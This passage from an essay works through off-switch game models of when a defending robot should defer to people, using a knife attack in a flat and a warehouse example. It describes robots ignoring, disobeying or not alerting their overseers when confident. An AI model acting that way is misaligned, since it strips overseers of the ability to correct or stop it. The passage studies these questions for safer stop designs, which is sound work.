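In the last row, the robot would do better to switch itself off than to ask. Without a delay, asking is better than switching off as long as the judge errs less than about 43% of the time. If the delay halves the benefit, asking is better only if she errs less than about 27% of the time. A person with half a second to judge a knife fight might err more often than that.

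Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a person who sometimes errs. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, the gain from deferring, compared with the robot's next best choice, is

gain = σ²r − |μ|c

Here μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² is the variance around it. The average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value is r, and c is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore most useful when the robot is very unsure and her decisions closely follow what is good for her.

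A robot that was certain the push was worth +10 would do better to ignore the judge who errs 10% of the time, because deferring to her would be worth only 9. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, under several models of imperfect human judgement, that a robot must be uncertain to have a reason to defer. This is a problem because people most need to stop a robot when it has misread the scene and is sure that it hasn't.

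Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Reasons a robot might still not defer

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an uncertain robot might not defer, partly because it might not value learning what the person wants. For example, a robot designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information that could turn out to be misleading.

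The robot might also misunderstand her answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant would do better not to ask if it confused "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time. A robot listening for the word "stop" during a fight could easily make errors more often than that, which is a reason to give people a button as well.

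Neth adds that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously makes them follow the decision rules in these games. The game therefore shows what a certain kind of ideal robot would do, but it is weak evidence about a robot a company could buy.

A robot could instead obey every order, but people sometimes give bad ones. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot with a correct model of a person does better by working out what she wants and sometimes disobeying her. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, it becomes less obedient than it should be. In the flat, a robot whose software had no concept of self-harm might treat the man's order to let go as a trick. Milli and colleagues conclude that for now robots should err on the side of obeying. A hard-wired button is one way to ensure this, because it cuts the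 power regardless of what the software has inferred.

### When the robot and the person see different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. The code suits either an old operating system or a new one, and only the assistant knows which. Only the user knows which system she has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

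| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide knowing only which system she has. Running the code is worth −1 on average if her system is old, so she refuses, and +2 if it is new, so she agrees. The average value overall is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, with the user answering as before. So an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants can still have good reason to act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

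Giving people more information doesn't always help. In a variant of the example, the assistant asks the user less often when she knows more about her own system. It may also ask less when it can send her a limited message. But if it could tell her everything it had seen, it could safely leave every decision to her.

The robot in the flat may have seen the man climb in through a window, and the neighbour may recognise him as the woman's son. Both facts matter, but the robot and the neighbour don't have time to exchange everything they know. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking has no downside, which is false in a knife attack.

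*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original game to repeated decisions in which an AI system learns when to act and when to ask. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds on it to show how a supervisor can fail to use a stop that works. A warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will fall. The supervisor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The job is worth +430 if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so she expects

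0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

She would therefore let the robot continue even if it asked. Since asking has a downside and wouldn't change her decision, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If they both understood a request as a warning, she would stop the robot.

A care company could use this idea by having the robot ask only when it detects a specific danger, such as a child standing behind the man. Supervisors would have to learn to treat each request as a warning, and the requests would no longer signal danger if the robot asked about every push. In Tong's model, though, the supervisor can't intervene unless the robot asks, and an emergency stop should not have that restriction.

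### Who can reach the switch

In these models, one person controls the switch and is at least trying to do what is best. But there are at least two people in the flat, and one may be trying to kill the other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that some people shouldn't have a switch. They imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a "big red off switch". The toddler might press it without understanding it. An attacker who knew what a button on the robot did could use it to disable the woman's defender almost at once.

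Restricting the switch causes the opposite problem. If the robot wrongly grabs a man and the switch needs a code, a fingerprint or the company's permission, neither he nor a neighbour who sees the mistake can stop the robot.

A man held by the robot has a reason to press the switch whether he is guilty or innocent, so pressing it doesn't show which he is. In the off-switch game, deferring to him would be worth exactly as much as switching off. No lock could let him use the switch only if he was innocent, because it would have to tell whether he was the attacker, and a robot that could do that reliably would not have grabbed an innocent man.

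Whether to let him use it depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that he is an attacker, R the harm he would do if he got free, and C the harm that an innocent man would suffer in the robot's grip until somebody authorised released him. Keeping the switch from him does less harm on average when

pR > (1 − p)C

If p is 0.91, R only has to exceed about a tenth of C. If p is 0.01, as it was for a single alarm when attacks were rare, R has to exceed 99 times C. A restricted switch is therefore easiest to defend on a robot that is usually right and holds people gently, and much harder to defend if the grip could break a bone or stop someone breathing.

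Even if only the victim has the switch, her attacker could force her to press it. Cooney and colleagues also warn that bystanders and victims may try to stop a defending robot because they misunderstand it, distrust robots or feel attached to the attacker.

An attacker might be able to stop the robot without the switch by tipping it over. Cooney and colleagues ask whether only robots that are hard to topple, such as short, heavy ones with a wide base, should be allowed to defend people. A company may also have little freedom to restrict the switch, since an emergency stop has to be available at all times.

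### Four proposals for a better stop

Designers could reduce the access problem by changing what the stop does as well as who can use it. The four designs below are untested proposals, and the table shows how they should work in principle.

| Proposal | If the man is attacking | If the man is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can halt force, but only an authorised person can resume it | He can end the defence himself | He or a neighbour can free him |
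| Separate stops for force and movement | He can end the force, but the robot can still follow him or block his way | He can free himself, but the robot may keep following him |
| Force ends unless a person keeps consenting | The defence lasts only while the supervisor and the connection do | The supervisor can free him by letting go of a control |
| The stop leaves the robot shielding the victim | The woman keeps some protection | The robot may keep him from someone who needs his help |

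Letting anyone press a button to stop the robot from using force is similar to the override by Arkin and colleagues, which makes it easier to block an attack than to permit one. This would suit a hospital ward with guards nearby, because they could soon protect the victim if someone pressed the button wrongly. But if a man were stabbing a woman in a flat, he could press the button and keep stabbing her while an employee decided whether the robot should defend her again.

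With separate stops, one button would end pushing and gripping, and another would halt the wheels. After the man pressed the force button, the robot could still sound an alarm or stay beside the woman. In a fire, a firefighter could halt the wheels without making the robot drop the person it was carrying. But force and movement are hard to separate, since a heavy robot that drives between two people uses force on anyone who doesn't move. People under stress may also press the wrong button.

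Continued consent would work like a dead-man switch. An employee would hold down a control while the robot restrained the man, and the robot would let go within about a second after she released the control. One person would be responsible for the force as long as it lasted, which partly meets Sparrow's objection about responsibility. But an attacker could free himself with a radio jammer, and the employee couldn't watch other robots properly while she held the control. Cooney and colleagues suggest that one robot might need several operators, because a mistake could kill someone. They also point out that people who supervise partly autonomous machines can be slow to take over in an emergency, so the employee would need to be watching before the robot grabbed anyone.

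A shielding stop would end all pushing and gripping but leave the robot's body in front of the victim. A wheeled robot could do this with its power off if its brakes held it in place, but a two-legged robot would fall. The shield would work only if the robot were already between the victim and her attacker. In a narrow hallway, the stopped robot might also trap her with the attacker.

A company could combine these designs in a robot that restrains an attacker. An employee would have to keep approving the hold, anyone in the room could loosen the grip, and the robot would then brake in front of the woman. The attacker could still get free, but he would have a heavy machine in his way, and she might have a few seconds to leave.

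Researchers could test such a combination with actors, some playing attackers and others playing people trying to help. Bystanders who didn't know which scene they were watching would have access to the stop. The researchers could then count how often each design freed an attacker and how often it left an innocent person in the robot's grip.
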